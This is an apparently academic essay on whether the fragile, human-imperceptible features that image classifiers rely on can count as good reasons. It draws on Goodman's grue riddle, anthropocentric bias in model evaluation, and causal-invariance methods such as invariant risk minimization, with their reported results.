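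For labels like these, the features that people use have an advantage in unforeseen cases. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. No such animal exists, so the correct label depends on what people would call the picture, and they nearly always go by shape. A network that goes by shape will agree with them, but one that relies on texture or a fragile pattern will agree only as long as that feature happens to accompany the shape. A feature's similarity to the ones people use is therefore evidence that it will keep working, because people decide which labels are correct.

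This reply is reasonable, but it supports a human standard for answers more than for methods. A network that used an invisible pattern but still labelled every picture as people would, including pictures altered to fool it, would fully meet the human standard for answers. Human practice also varies. Bell and Wang cite Henrich and colleagues, who reported in 2010 that key findings about visual perception differed substantially when researchers repeated the tests outside Western societies.

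Some images may have no correct label. Buckner argues that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image "really" depicts, since someone created it to make people and networks disagree. This is plausible for the orange-yellow blob that a network labelled "bagel", but less convincing for the altered panda, because the original photograph showed a panda.

### Targets that people do not settle

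Human classification does not determine the shape of a protein, whether a patient survives, or whether a chess position contains a forced mate, meaning that one player can checkmate the other however the opponent plays. People invented the rules of chess, but given those rules, whether there is a forced mate does not depend on how anyone sees the board. If people and a program disagree about such a target, the people may be wrong.

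A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Predicting the shape is hard because the chain could fold in so many ways (10¹⁴³, by one estimate Buckner cites). Scientists had relied on models of the forces and energies involved. These models are elegant and intelligible, but their accuracy seemed to have reached a limit. AlphaFold, a deep learning system, beat the best of them on 40 of 43 test proteins when it first entered the field's regular competition.

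Buckner speculates that such success may depend on "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread along the whole chain. He suggests these could be like the fragile features of photographs, which are also predictive, spread over the whole input and hard for people to understand. The same trait might then make image classifiers easy to fool and networks good at predicting proteins.

Buckner offers this claim only for the sake of argument, and the evidence for it is thin. The study he cites, by Gainza and colleagues, concerns how patterns on proteins' surfaces affect their interactions, not how a chain folds. A complex pattern also need not be fragile. Changing a photograph's brightness by two steps never changes what object it shows, but replacing a single amino acid sometimes makes a real protein misfold. If a small change to the chain did alter a network's prediction, the network might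 therefore be right.

But if the fingerprints exist, the fact that biologists don't use them is not an objection. Biologists could still object that the fingerprints work only for proteins like those already measured, that they accompany a shape without helping to produce it, or that nobody can check them. Buckner's test of intervening on a feature could settle whether they merely accompany a shape, for instance if a network predicted how much of certain helper molecules, called chaperones, researchers would need to add to produce one. He also points out that an explanation can be precise, factually accurate and consistent with other theories as well as easy to understand, and scientists might accept one that is harder to understand if it is better in those other ways.

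People's opinions can still affect a network's score through the labels. If doctors decide which X-rays in a collection show pneumonia, the score measures the network's agreement with those doctors. If a network detected the disease better than they did, each correct disagreement with them would count as an error.

### Indicators and constituents

If a feature is a wrong reason whenever it is not part of what makes the answer true, then most of the reasons people use are wrong, as every fragile feature seems to be. An *indicator* of a label tends to occur with it, while a *constituent* is part of what makes the label correct. Bell and Wang cite Singla and Feizi, who classify flowers as a spurious feature for recognising insects because flowers are not part of what defines an insect. But the outline in a photograph does not make something an insect either, since a good plastic model has the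 same outline. Similarly, a horse that has lost its tail is still a horse, so people who recognise horses by their ears and tails are also relying on indicators.

An indicator can be dependable without causing anything. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Statisticians would call this correlation spurious, because changing the tide would not change the light. But someone could still use the light to predict the tide reasonably well, and the relationship is as stable as the moon's orbit.

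In some tasks, the input contains the facts that make an answer correct. Everything that determines whether there is a forced mate is on the chessboard, apart from a few facts about earlier moves. A program could work out the mate from the position or guess it from something that often goes with one, such as an exposed king, and it is reasonable to say that the guess rests on the wrong thing. But a photograph doesn't record the biology and ancestry that make an animal a horse. Ears and fragile patterns in the image are both only evidence that the animal is a horse, so the same complaint applies to both and cannot distinguish them.

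A horse's ears appear in a photograph because they are part of the horse, while a source tag appears because of who uploaded the photograph. For most fragile features, nobody knows whether they are more like the ears or the tag.

### Human yardsticks

Critics may also hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this *anthropofabulation*, or scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. He replies to four criticisms of deep networks: that they need too much data, that adversarial examples fool them, that nobody can interpret them, and that they exploit the scoring system instead of solving the problem. On data, critics note that the Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner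 answers that people learn from more examples than is commonly supposed. He also argues that human decisions are opaque and that people are notorious for exploiting rewards.

These replies make it harder to fault only machines for having reasons that nobody can check. They do not make an opaque reason a good one, in a machine or a person. Buckner says he is not trying to establish a deep similarity between networks and human thought. He also sets aside the objection that networks cannot tell causes from correlations, so the worry about mere indicators remains.

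A comparison can also be unfair if one side faces an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from cognitive science between *competence*, what a system knows or can do, and *performance*, what it shows on a given occasion. He recommends "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and machines work under similar constraints. Elsayed and colleagues did something like this when they gave their networks a filter that imitates the blur of human vision. By this standard, people who avoid answering "gibbon" only because they cannot see the change to the image have not shown a better concept of a panda than the network has. This defence of the network does not apply to attacks that people can see.

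*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms of bias. One, *auxiliary oversight*, is the assumption that a model's failure always shows that it lacks the ability being tested. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

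*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that any difference from the human method shows that a model's solution is not general, however well the model performs. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has learned a general but unfamiliar way to add with one that looks up sums in a memorised table. Only the first is competent at addition, because the second cannot handle sums missing from its table, and this judgment does not depend on how people add.

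Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so human thought is the proper standard. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat those abilities as a guide to what to look for, not a list of requirements. If the definition of an ability included the physical means people use to exercise it, no computer could have that ability, and no experiment would be needed to show it.

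This argument against requiring human methods is sound, but it does not show that fragile features are acceptable reasons. By the standard of generality that Millière and Rathkopf propose, a feature that predicts the labels of new photographs but fails after a tiny change is only partly general. There is also a risk of excusing every failure as a slip. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that researchers often overlook people's grammatical mistakes when they assess human competence but count a model's mistakes against it. For a fair comparison, it suggests discounting some errors on both sides or counting errors on both sides in properly matched tests.

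### An explanation and an attack with the same form

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, present a puzzle about what it takes for something to seem like a reason. Wachter and colleagues had proposed that people affected by an automated decision should receive a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different result. A bank might tell an applicant: "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000", and add that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such an explanation for an input x with output y, one looks for the x′ that minimises

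d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ ≠ y

where f is the model, y′ is the other output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. Exactly the same formula defines an adversarial example. Yet the sentence about income seems to give a reason, and the faint pattern that turns "panda" into "gibbon" does not.

Wachter and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference. One is that work on adversarial examples uses unsuitable measures of distance, which favour tiny changes to many pixels over a large change to a few. Browne and Swift reply that Su and colleagues could fool a network on most images by changing one clearly visible pixel, and that this change explains nothing either. The other explanation is that altered images, unlike a higher income, do not belong to any possible world. But adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera,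 so they can exist in the actual world.

Browne and Swift's own solution is that income means something to people, unlike the value of a pixel. They imagine an explanation that refers to a network's internal units. For example, the network labelled a picture "building" because a unit that usually responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and the label would have been "car" if the activation had been 0.87. This would make sense to people, but it requires units with clear meanings. Researchers have found a unit that responds to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

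One of the two results explains something to a person because it has meaning for them, but that does not make the reason it reveals a good one. Browne and Swift note that a counterfactual could show that a hiring decision depended on an applicant's race, which would fully explain the decision and give everyone grounds to reject it.

The two cases differ in whether the correct answer can change, as well as in meaning. Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 writes £45,000 on the form. The number is as meaningful as before, but changing it is now an attack, because the applicant's real income is the same and the bank should still refuse. Altering the pixels of a panda photograph is like lying on the form, since the animal stays the same and so does the correct answer. A real pay rise changes the applicant, and a different decision may then be correct. So if there is a correct answer to compare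 with, one can tell an attack from an honest change without asking whether people understand the feature.

For loans and job applications, that condition is often not met. Browne and Swift contrast predicting the price of a house, which can be checked against the sale, with deciding who gets a loan, where the output creates the outcome. A rejected applicant either would or would not have repaid, but the refusal prevents anyone from finding out. The argument at the start of this section then cannot be made, because nobody can show that the feature predicts correctly.

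## Goodman's riddle and which features may be projected to new cases

When the correct answers are known, one can count how often a feature has predicted them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that such a record does not settle what to expect next, because the same record fits many incompatible expectations. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, based on lectures he gave in London in 1953, Goodman (1983) starts from David Hume's view that people form habits of expectation from the regularities they experience. Hume overlooked the fact that only some regularities have this effect. For example, every word Goodman's audience had heard from him so far came before the last sentence of his lecture, but nobody concluded that every word they would ever hear from him would come before it.

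### Green and grue

Suppose every emerald examined before a certain time t was green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it was examined before t and is green, or if it was not examined before t and is blue. No stone has to change colour at t. Every emerald examined before t is then grue as well as green. If instances support a generalisation, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the first implies that an emerald first examined at t or later will be green and the second that it will be blue. Goodman calls a predicate *projectible* if its past association with an outcome supports expecting that outcome in new cases. His "new riddle of induction" is to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

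One might reply that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time and combines two ordinary colours. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, explains why this doesn't work. Call a thing "bleen" if someone examined it before t and it is blue, or if nobody did and it is green. Then

green = (grue and examined before t) or (bleen and not examined before t)

To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

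*Induction With and Without Natural Properties* (Thorn and Schurz, 2024) shows that a ban on predicates that refer to particular times or places also fails. The ban would rule out "born in France", even though a random sample of a group is a good basis for estimating how many members were born there. It would also allow some predicates that should not be projected. No two people are exactly alike, so one could describe each person in a sample in complete detail and then define a predicate that applies to anyone who fits one of those descriptions or is left-handed. Everyone in the sample satisfies this predicate, which mentions no time or place, but projecting it would mean concluding that everyone outside the sample is left-handed.

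### Entrenchment

Goodman's answer is that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, the one with much better entrenched predicates overrides the other. Goodman therefore traces the difference between valid and invalid predictions to how people have described the world, writing that "the roots of inductive validity are to be found in our use of language".

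Goodman thinks this counts as a justification. People justify a rule of deduction by showing that it agrees with the deductions they accept, and they justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules. He argues that people justify induction the same way, by bringing rules and particular inferences into agreement.

This account makes past human usage the standard for projection. Under it, a community that had always predicted with "grue" would be right to continue. A fragile feature that nobody has named or used would start with no entrenchment, however well it predicts. The charge of anthropocentrism would then be correct, but it would apply to all induction, not just to people's complaints about machines.

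Entrenchment is also hard to measure. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato asks whether an experiment that someone repeats at home thousands of times a day should count as much as one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. He also points out that entrenchment favours an old theory with many ad hoc corrections over a new theory that is simple and accurate, whereas scientists would choose the new one.

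### The same riddle for a learning machine

A machine faces the riddle whenever two rules give the same answers on all its training data. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating probabilities, shows why more data of the same kind will not help:

odds after the data = [P(data | rule A) / P(data | rule B)] × odds before the data

Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue". A green emerald examined before t is equally probable under both rules, so the fraction in brackets is 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many such emeralds we examine. An emerald first examined after t does change the odds. If there is a 1% chance of mistaking one colour for the other, an emerald that looks green raises them to 891 to 1, and one that looks blue changes them to 11 to 1 in favour of "grue". Until we examine an emerald of this kind, the preference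 for "green" depends only on the prior odds, and Scorzato objects that a Bayesian needs some further principle to choose those.

Thorn and Schurz use an example from Johannesson to make the difficulty more general. A device accepts any whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and outputs 0 or 1. Someone tries 1,000 inputs at random, and the outputs all fit a function f, for example 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. Another function, f*, gives the same outputs for those 1,000 inputs and the opposite output for the other 999,001, so any guess about an untried input that is right under f is wrong under f*. Every function that fits the data has an opposite of this kind. If all these functions are equally likely, every method of guessing is therefore right half the time on average.

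The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, extend this argument to learning methods in general. They show that no method predicts better than any other on inputs outside its training data when results are averaged over all possible rules with equal weight. Learning can still work, since there is no reason to think that all possible rules are equally likely in the real world. But a learner must favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well, and its success depends on whether those preferences suit the world.

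Computer scientists call such a preference an *inductive bias*. A network's inductive bias is its disposition to project some features and not others. It comes from the network's design and training, so nobody has to write it down as a list of prior odds. For example, a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture, so if it learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it will also detect it in another.

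People and networks can therefore learn from similar pictures and project different features. In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape and texture nearly always occur together, so the photographs provide little guidance about which one to use. The picture of a cat with elephant skin separated the two, and people and networks mostly projected different ones. An adversarial example similarly separates ears from fragile patterns. As with the first emerald examined after t, two features that used to agree now support different predictions.

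### Similarity, nature and geometry

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine traced people's inductive bias to evolution. He argued that people see green things as similar, but not grue things, because ancestors whose sense of similarity led them to wrong expectations tended to die before having children. If so, the entrenchment of "green" is not a historical accident, and people have some reason to trust groupings that seem natural to them.

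However, natural selection could act only on predictions about times that are now past. If t is still in the future, ancestors who expected emeralds to be grue would have made the same predictions as those who expected them to be green, and would have survived just as often. A follower of Quine might reply that a brain needs a clock as well as eyes to keep track of grue, but that argument appeals to simplicity rather than survival. Selection also doesn't always favour accuracy, since mistaking a boulder for a bear is safer for a hiker than failing to recognise a bear.

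Quine did not regard the inborn sense of similarity as final. Buckner quotes his prediction that mature sciences would "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal", until only the predicates of the most successful theories mattered. Dolphins look like fish, for instance, but biologists have learned enough about them to classify them as mammals.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks of them, and that things sharing a natural property really are alike. On this view, a learner should prefer rules that use natural properties, which may include some that people cannot perceive. This avoids making people the standard, but it doesn't explain how a learner could recognise a natural property. Scorzato asks why quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, should count as more natural than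 many grue-like inventions. If the answer is that the best physical theories mention quarks, then we are using successful theories to identify natural properties, so we can't use naturalness to choose which theories to project. He adds that someone could build an absurd theory entirely from natural properties by combining a crude law with a long list of exceptions.

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors gave Quine's idea of similarity a geometric form. In a *conceptual space*, each dimension stands for a quality and nearby points represent similar things. The space for colours has dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness. Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that a natural property corresponds to a *convex* region, one that contains every point between any two of its points. Green occupies such a region. Grue needs an extra dimension for time, and its region switches from green to blue at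 t, so a point between two grue points may not be grue.

The result depends on the choice of dimensions, because grue can be convex in a space with an axis for grue and bleen. Gärdenfors replies that people's conceptual spaces are not arbitrary, since people acquired them by dealing with the world and evolution eliminated the bad ones. This reply has the same problems as Quine's answer. Convexity in people's conceptual spaces may describe which properties they project, but it does not explain why those properties should hold of new cases. To explain that, one would have to add that the convex regions correspond to real divisions in nature, as Lewis might say.

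The choice of space matters even more for networks. In a standard classifier, the last layer divides the space of the second-to-last layer's outputs with flat boundaries, so the region for each category is convex. When a network labels an altered picture of a panda "gibbon", the picture falls within a convex "gibbon" region in that space, so convexity can count against the answer only if we measure it in a human conceptual space.

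### Random samples and short descriptions

Thorn and Schurz ask when a sample is a reliable guide to the population it comes from, rather than which properties are natural. They require random sampling and *domain stability*, which roughly means that choosing an object for the sample does not change its other properties. They simulated samples of 100 objects from a population of 10,000. When a property did not depend on which objects were in the sample, its frequencies in the sample and the population differed by less than 0.04 on average, even in the worst case. This was true of properties that applied to completely random collections of objects.

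Thorn and Schurz also tested a property like grue. An object had this property if it was in the sample and green, or outside the sample and not green. If every object in the population is green, the whole sample has this property but only 1% of the population does, so estimating the population's share from the sample's gives an error of 0.99. On this account, grue is a problem because whether an emerald is grue depends on whether someone examined it, whereas its colour does not. Thorn and Schurz hold that this is a matter of fact, and that someone who grew up with "grue" and insisted on the reverse would be mistaken.

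Natural properties still have an advantage when data are scarce. Thorn and Schurz simulated objects that form clusters in a space of four qualities, and found that predictions from small samples were more reliable when based on properties that matched the clusters. An inductive bias towards such properties would help a learner that has seen few examples, but wouldn't be essential for one that has seen many.

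The account is less helpful when someone constructs a rule after seeing the sample. If every squirrel has a unique weight, one can define a predicate that applies to any squirrel whose weight matches one in the sample. This predicate passes the original test because a squirrel's weight does not depend on whether anyone catches it. Thorn and Schurz therefore have to add rules to exclude it. Under those rules, neither f nor f* is projectible from the device's 1,000 outputs alone. To prefer f, one needs prior expectations about what such devices usually compute. Training a network is similar, because the training data determine which features it learns.

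Scorzato looks for the missing principle in simplicity. But any theory looks simple in a language made for it. If someone invents a symbol Ξ that stands for the theory's entire content, the theory becomes "Ξ = 0". Scorzato therefore requires each theory to come with a list of the quantities it treats as directly measurable. Each direct measurement must give one value with one continuous range of error, such as 20 ± 1 °C, not "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C".

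Grue fails this requirement. Suppose someone looks at a new emerald close to time t with an imprecise clock. Its colour has one small range of error, but in terms of grue and bleen the result splits into two separate possibilities. Long after t, a person with a bag of green emeralds and no record of when people first examined them can't tell which ones are grue. One therefore has to work out grueness from colour and time, and a theory about grue must include that extra step. Scorzato defines the complexity of a theory M as

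C(M) = min over M′ ≡ M of length[P(M′)]

where M′ ranges over all versions of M that are logically equivalent to it and allow the same measurements with the same precision, and P(M′) is the list of assumptions in each version. Scientists should drop a theory if another is simpler and at least as accurate.

This explains well what is wrong with "Ξ = 0", but it is less useful for comparing ears with fragile patterns. A camera measures pixel values directly, and both a fragile pattern and the network's method of detecting ears are functions of those values. Either function may take millions of numbers to write down. "It has a horse's ears" is a short description only for someone who can already recognise ears. Scorzato also supports his definition by arguing that it reproduces the choices on which scientists broadly agree, so human practice is still the final test.

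### Fragile features and Quine's answer

Buckner argues that fragile features reopen the riddle because they are not natural in Quine's sense. People see no similarity between two photographs that share a fragile pattern, and they did not evolve to group such photographs together. Yet some of these patterns predict the labels of unaltered photographs. Quine's argument gives people a practical reason to trust their sense of similarity, but it doesn't show that predicates outside that sense fail to project. Buckner suggests that deep learning may let science start instead from features that people never evolved to notice. If those features improved prediction and control, someone who shares Quine's pragmatism should accept them.

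He sees an obstacle in the nature of explanation. Some philosophers think a successful explanation must produce a feeling of understanding, which people may never have about patterns they cannot perceive. This obstacle concerns what people want from science, and a feature could be projectible whether or not anyone understands it.

The comparison with grue doesn't fit every fragile feature, though. "Grue" has no successes of its own, since it agrees with "green" on every emerald examined before t. The fragile features in the fixed-label experiment did have successes of their own, because the shapes in those training pictures pointed to the wrong labels. The features that Goh calls containments are closer to grue, since they predict only because they include a robust feature, and Buckner sees little reason for science to keep them. Other fragile features are more like a colour that people can't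 see. They don't pose Goodman's problem of choosing between rules with the same record, but they are counterexamples to the idea that only what seems similar to people is projectible.

### What success on held-out data shows

Buckner's argument depends on success with held-out test photographs. This success may show that a feature is projectible, or it may only be like finding more green emeralds before time t, which fit "grue" as well as "green."

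A held-out test exposes a classifier that has merely stored its training photographs. Its perfect record in training depends on which photographs were in the training data, just as the whole sample was grue in the simulation because of which items were drawn. But if researchers fix a feature before they draw the test photographs, its success can't depend on which ones they draw. Thorn and Schurz's reasoning then applies, so the feature's success rate in the test is a good estimate of its success rate across the whole source. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test photographs. If they are a random sample of their source, the network that scored 43.7% after training on fixed labels would very probably score within about one percentage point of that across the source.

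But the test covers only that source. A fragile pattern might indicate a horse in all photographs, or it might indicate a horse in photographs from this source and a ship in photographs from anywhere else. Both rules get the same score on every held-out photograph, so if the odds between them were 9 to 1 before the test, they would still be 9 to 1 after a million more photographs from this source. The source plays the role that the time t plays in Goodman's riddle. Something like the second rule, though it sounds contrived, may have been true of the metal token in the chest X-rays.

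One can write the same two rules for a horse's ears, and the test would not distinguish between them either. People are confident that ears indicate horses elsewhere because they have seen horses in many other conditions and know that ears are part of the animal. Nobody has comparable evidence about the fragile pattern. To get it, researchers would have to test the pattern under different conditions, because more photographs from the same source cannot provide it.

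## Stability across environments as a standard for features

Tests under different conditions could also supply a standard that defines good reasons without mentioning people. By this standard, a feature is good if its link with the correct answer stays the same across environments. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed procedures for choosing such features, mostly to find causes or to build models that keep working in new environments.

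### A cause and an effect

Suppose a model has to predict a number Y from two measurements, X₁ and X₂. X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. For example, Y might be the severity of an illness, X₁ a patient's exposure to a chemical and X₂ a clinic's measurement of a symptom. In formulas,

Y = X₁ + N

X₂ = Y + M

where X₁ varies around zero with variance 1, N is independent noise with variance 1, and M is independent noise with variance s. Some clinics have worse instruments than others, so s differs between them.

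In a clinic where s = 1, the best prediction is the average of X₁ and X₂. It misses Y by (N − M)/2, so its mean squared error is (1 + s)/4, or 0.5. Predicting from X₁ alone misses Y by N, which gives an error of 1, so including X₂ halves the error. But in a clinic where s = 4, the same average has an error of 1.25, while the error of X₁ alone is still 1.

X₂ is still useful in the second clinic, where the best rule is 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂, with an error of 0.8. X₂ should get less weight than before, but a model trained only in the first clinic cannot learn this. The shift also has to be fairly large to do harm, since the average has a lower error than X₁ alone as long as s is below 3.

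### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this difference to search for causes. If a set of features contains all the direct causes of Y, then Y depends on them in the same way whatever happens to the other variables, as long as nobody interferes with Y itself. In the simplest version, a set S of features is invariant if

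Y = μ + Σ γₖXₖ + ε (summing over the features k in S)

holds in every environment with the same constant μ, the same weights γₖ and the same distribution of the noise ε, which must be independent of the features in S. The features themselves may vary in any way between environments.

The procedure tests every possible set of features for invariance, including the empty set, and discards those that fail at a chosen significance level, such as 5%. It then reports only the features that belong to every remaining set. At the 5% level, if the test is sound, there is at least a 95% chance that all the reported features are direct causes. This is because the full set of direct causes has at least a 95% chance of passing the test, and if it passes, any feature common to all the remaining sets must belong to it.

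The example needs a third clinic, where s = 1 but X₁ has variance 4 because patients' exposure varies more.

| Features used | First clinic (s = 1) | Second clinic (s = 4) | Third clinic | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | No |
| X₁ | Weight 1, error 1 | Weight 1, error 1 | Weight 1, error 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | Weight 0.67 | Weight 0.33 | Weight 0.83 | No |
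| X₁ and X₂ | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | No |

Only X₁ survives. With just the first two clinics, the empty set would also survive, because Y has the same distribution in both. The empty set contains no features, so the procedure would report none.

The procedure is deliberately cautious. With a single environment it reports no causes, however much data there is, and adding environments can only lengthen the list of features it can identify. In data from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when researchers had knocked out other genes than when they had not. Once Peters and colleagues took the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, into account, they found no significant difference, so the second gene is a candidate cause of the first gene's activity. Confirming such a result takes further experiments, and *Discussion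 of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that it is difficult to check a causal discovery with the data at hand.

### Letting a network construct the stable features

Invariant causal prediction starts from a list of measured features, and each added feature doubles the number of sets to test. Forty features give about a trillion sets. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, and no single pixel is a plausible cause of anything. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed letting a network construct its own features and rewarding it for constructing stable ones.

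Arjovsky and colleagues use the example of a network that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well by classifying landscapes, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but the difference suggests that it may fail elsewhere. Ordinary training discards this information by mixing the photographs. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the same kind of information was lost in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different groups of writers, and the people who prepared the collection shuffled them so that training and test data would be alike.

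In invariant risk minimization, a network turns each input x into a representation Φ(x), and a final classifier predicts the label from Φ(x). The representation is called invariant if the same final classifier is best in every training environment. For the usual measures of error, this means the average label among inputs with a given Φ(x) is the same in every environment. Among invariant representations, the method looks for the one that predicts best. In the example with two clinics, it would choose X₁, whereas invariant causal prediction reports nothing.

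The ideal version is too hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the error in environment e, Φ is now the network's output itself, and λ sets how much stability matters. The slope is zero if multiplying all the outputs by a common factor w slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error in that environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method on coloured digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that a random quarter of the labels are reversed. The digit's shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. Each digit is coloured red or green so that colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

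| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied mainly on colour, which predicted the label better than shape did in both training environments. Invariant risk minimization produced a network that mostly avoided colour, although nobody had specified which feature was unstable. Avoiding colour lowered accuracy in the training environments by almost 17 percentage points.

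### Failures of invariant risk minimization

The method's guarantees are limited. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that stability in the training environments carries over to all others, but only if the number of training environments grows with the number of parameters in the representation. They could not prove a similar result for deep networks.

The computable penalty is also weaker than the ideal condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and the digit is not. A small calculation shows how an unstable rule can escape the penalty. Write the label, the digit's group and the colour as +1 or −1. Suppose the digit matches the label 90% of the time everywhere, and the colour matches it 90% of the time in one training environment and 95% in the other,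 independently of the digit once the label is fixed. The best rule that ignores colour is 0.8 × digit, with a mean squared error of 0.36. The rule

0.625 × digit + 0.331 × colour

has a penalty of zero in both environments and smaller errors, 0.24 and 0.20. The method therefore prefers it however large λ is. In an environment where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, its error rises to 0.76. Its yes-or-no answers still follow the digit, which has the larger weight, but its confidence depends on colour.

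According to *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), Rosenfeld and colleagues identified further major failures, and a series of revised methods followed. Results on realistic pictures were no better. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by two of the four researchers who had proposed invariant risk minimization, compared many methods for handling new environments on several image collections. Nastl and Hardt report that none of the methods systematically did better than ordinary training. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) makes a similar comparison on objects in art, clip art, product pictures and realistic pictures. Average accuracy was 60.6% with ordinary training, 58.0% with invariant risk minimization, and 62.5% with the best of the eleven methods.

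These failures count against a particular way of finding stable features. They do not show that stable features are bad reasons, because a network trained this way may still have relied on unstable ones. Testing the standard itself requires comparing features already known by other means to be stable or unstable.

### Causes compared with everything else

Nastl and Hardt made such a comparison with 16 prediction tasks on tables of personal data, in areas such as health, employment, education and voting. They used existing research to sort each task's features by their relation to the outcome. For diabetes, for example, they counted education, sex and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They called obesity and diet "arguably causal" because diabetes also affects people's weight and how they eat. They trained many kinds of model on each group of features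 and tested them in a new environment, such as people of a different race.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate in the new environment than models that used only causes. They also lost no more accuracy between the old environment and the new one. In the tasks where Nastl and Hardt could identify effects of the outcome, adding these effects to the causes improved predictions in the new environment. Invariant risk minimization and similar methods usually did about as well as standard models trained on causal or arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction and other procedures for finding causes either failed to run or chose features that did no better than the researchers' own selection.

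Part of the advantage of using all the features comes from having more information. In the task of predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as causes, and a model with so little information may predict poorly in every environment. The shifts between environments may also be too small to favor causes. In the clinics example, the average of X₁ and X₂ predicts better than X₁ alone unless s more than triples, and Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that models using only causes did better only after a strong shift. They do not dispute the theory, but they doubt that its assumptions hold for data like theirs, and they think supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which those methods succeed.

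Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the supposed causes in these tasks were often unstable. In the income prediction task, the features whose link with the outcome changed most between environments included place of birth and race, both of which Nastl and Hardt had classed as causes. The link hardly changed for many features that they had not classed as causes. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or unmeasured variables affected the outcome. Both possibilities would violate the conditions under which causes are stable.

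They also ran a simulation in which one feature kept its link with the outcome while the links of the other features could reverse. A model with all the features did better when no links reversed, and a model with only the stable feature did better when the other links reversed. The result is correct, but the simulation varies stability and hardly tests causation, because their formula computes the outcome partly from the features they call non-causal.

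The objection defends the theory well, but it makes causation less useful as a standard. If hidden variables can make real causes look unstable, and effects can be stable across every environment anyone cares about, then knowing that a feature is a cause does not settle whether to rely on it. Machlanski and colleagues themselves say that stability depends on context and that discarding symptoms when predicting an illness wastes information. So a feature has to be judged by how stable its link to the outcome is, whatever causes that link.

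### When the picture is an effect of the label

In image recognition, the direction of causation is unclear. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a conversation between two fictional students who disagree about it. One cites the computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf's view that a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the paper, so the picture is an effect of the label. The other replies that most image classifiers predict what human annotators would say, and the annotators look at the picture first, so the picture causes the label. They agree that only Schölkopf's view fits some tasks, such as predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, where the tumour causes both the image and the label.

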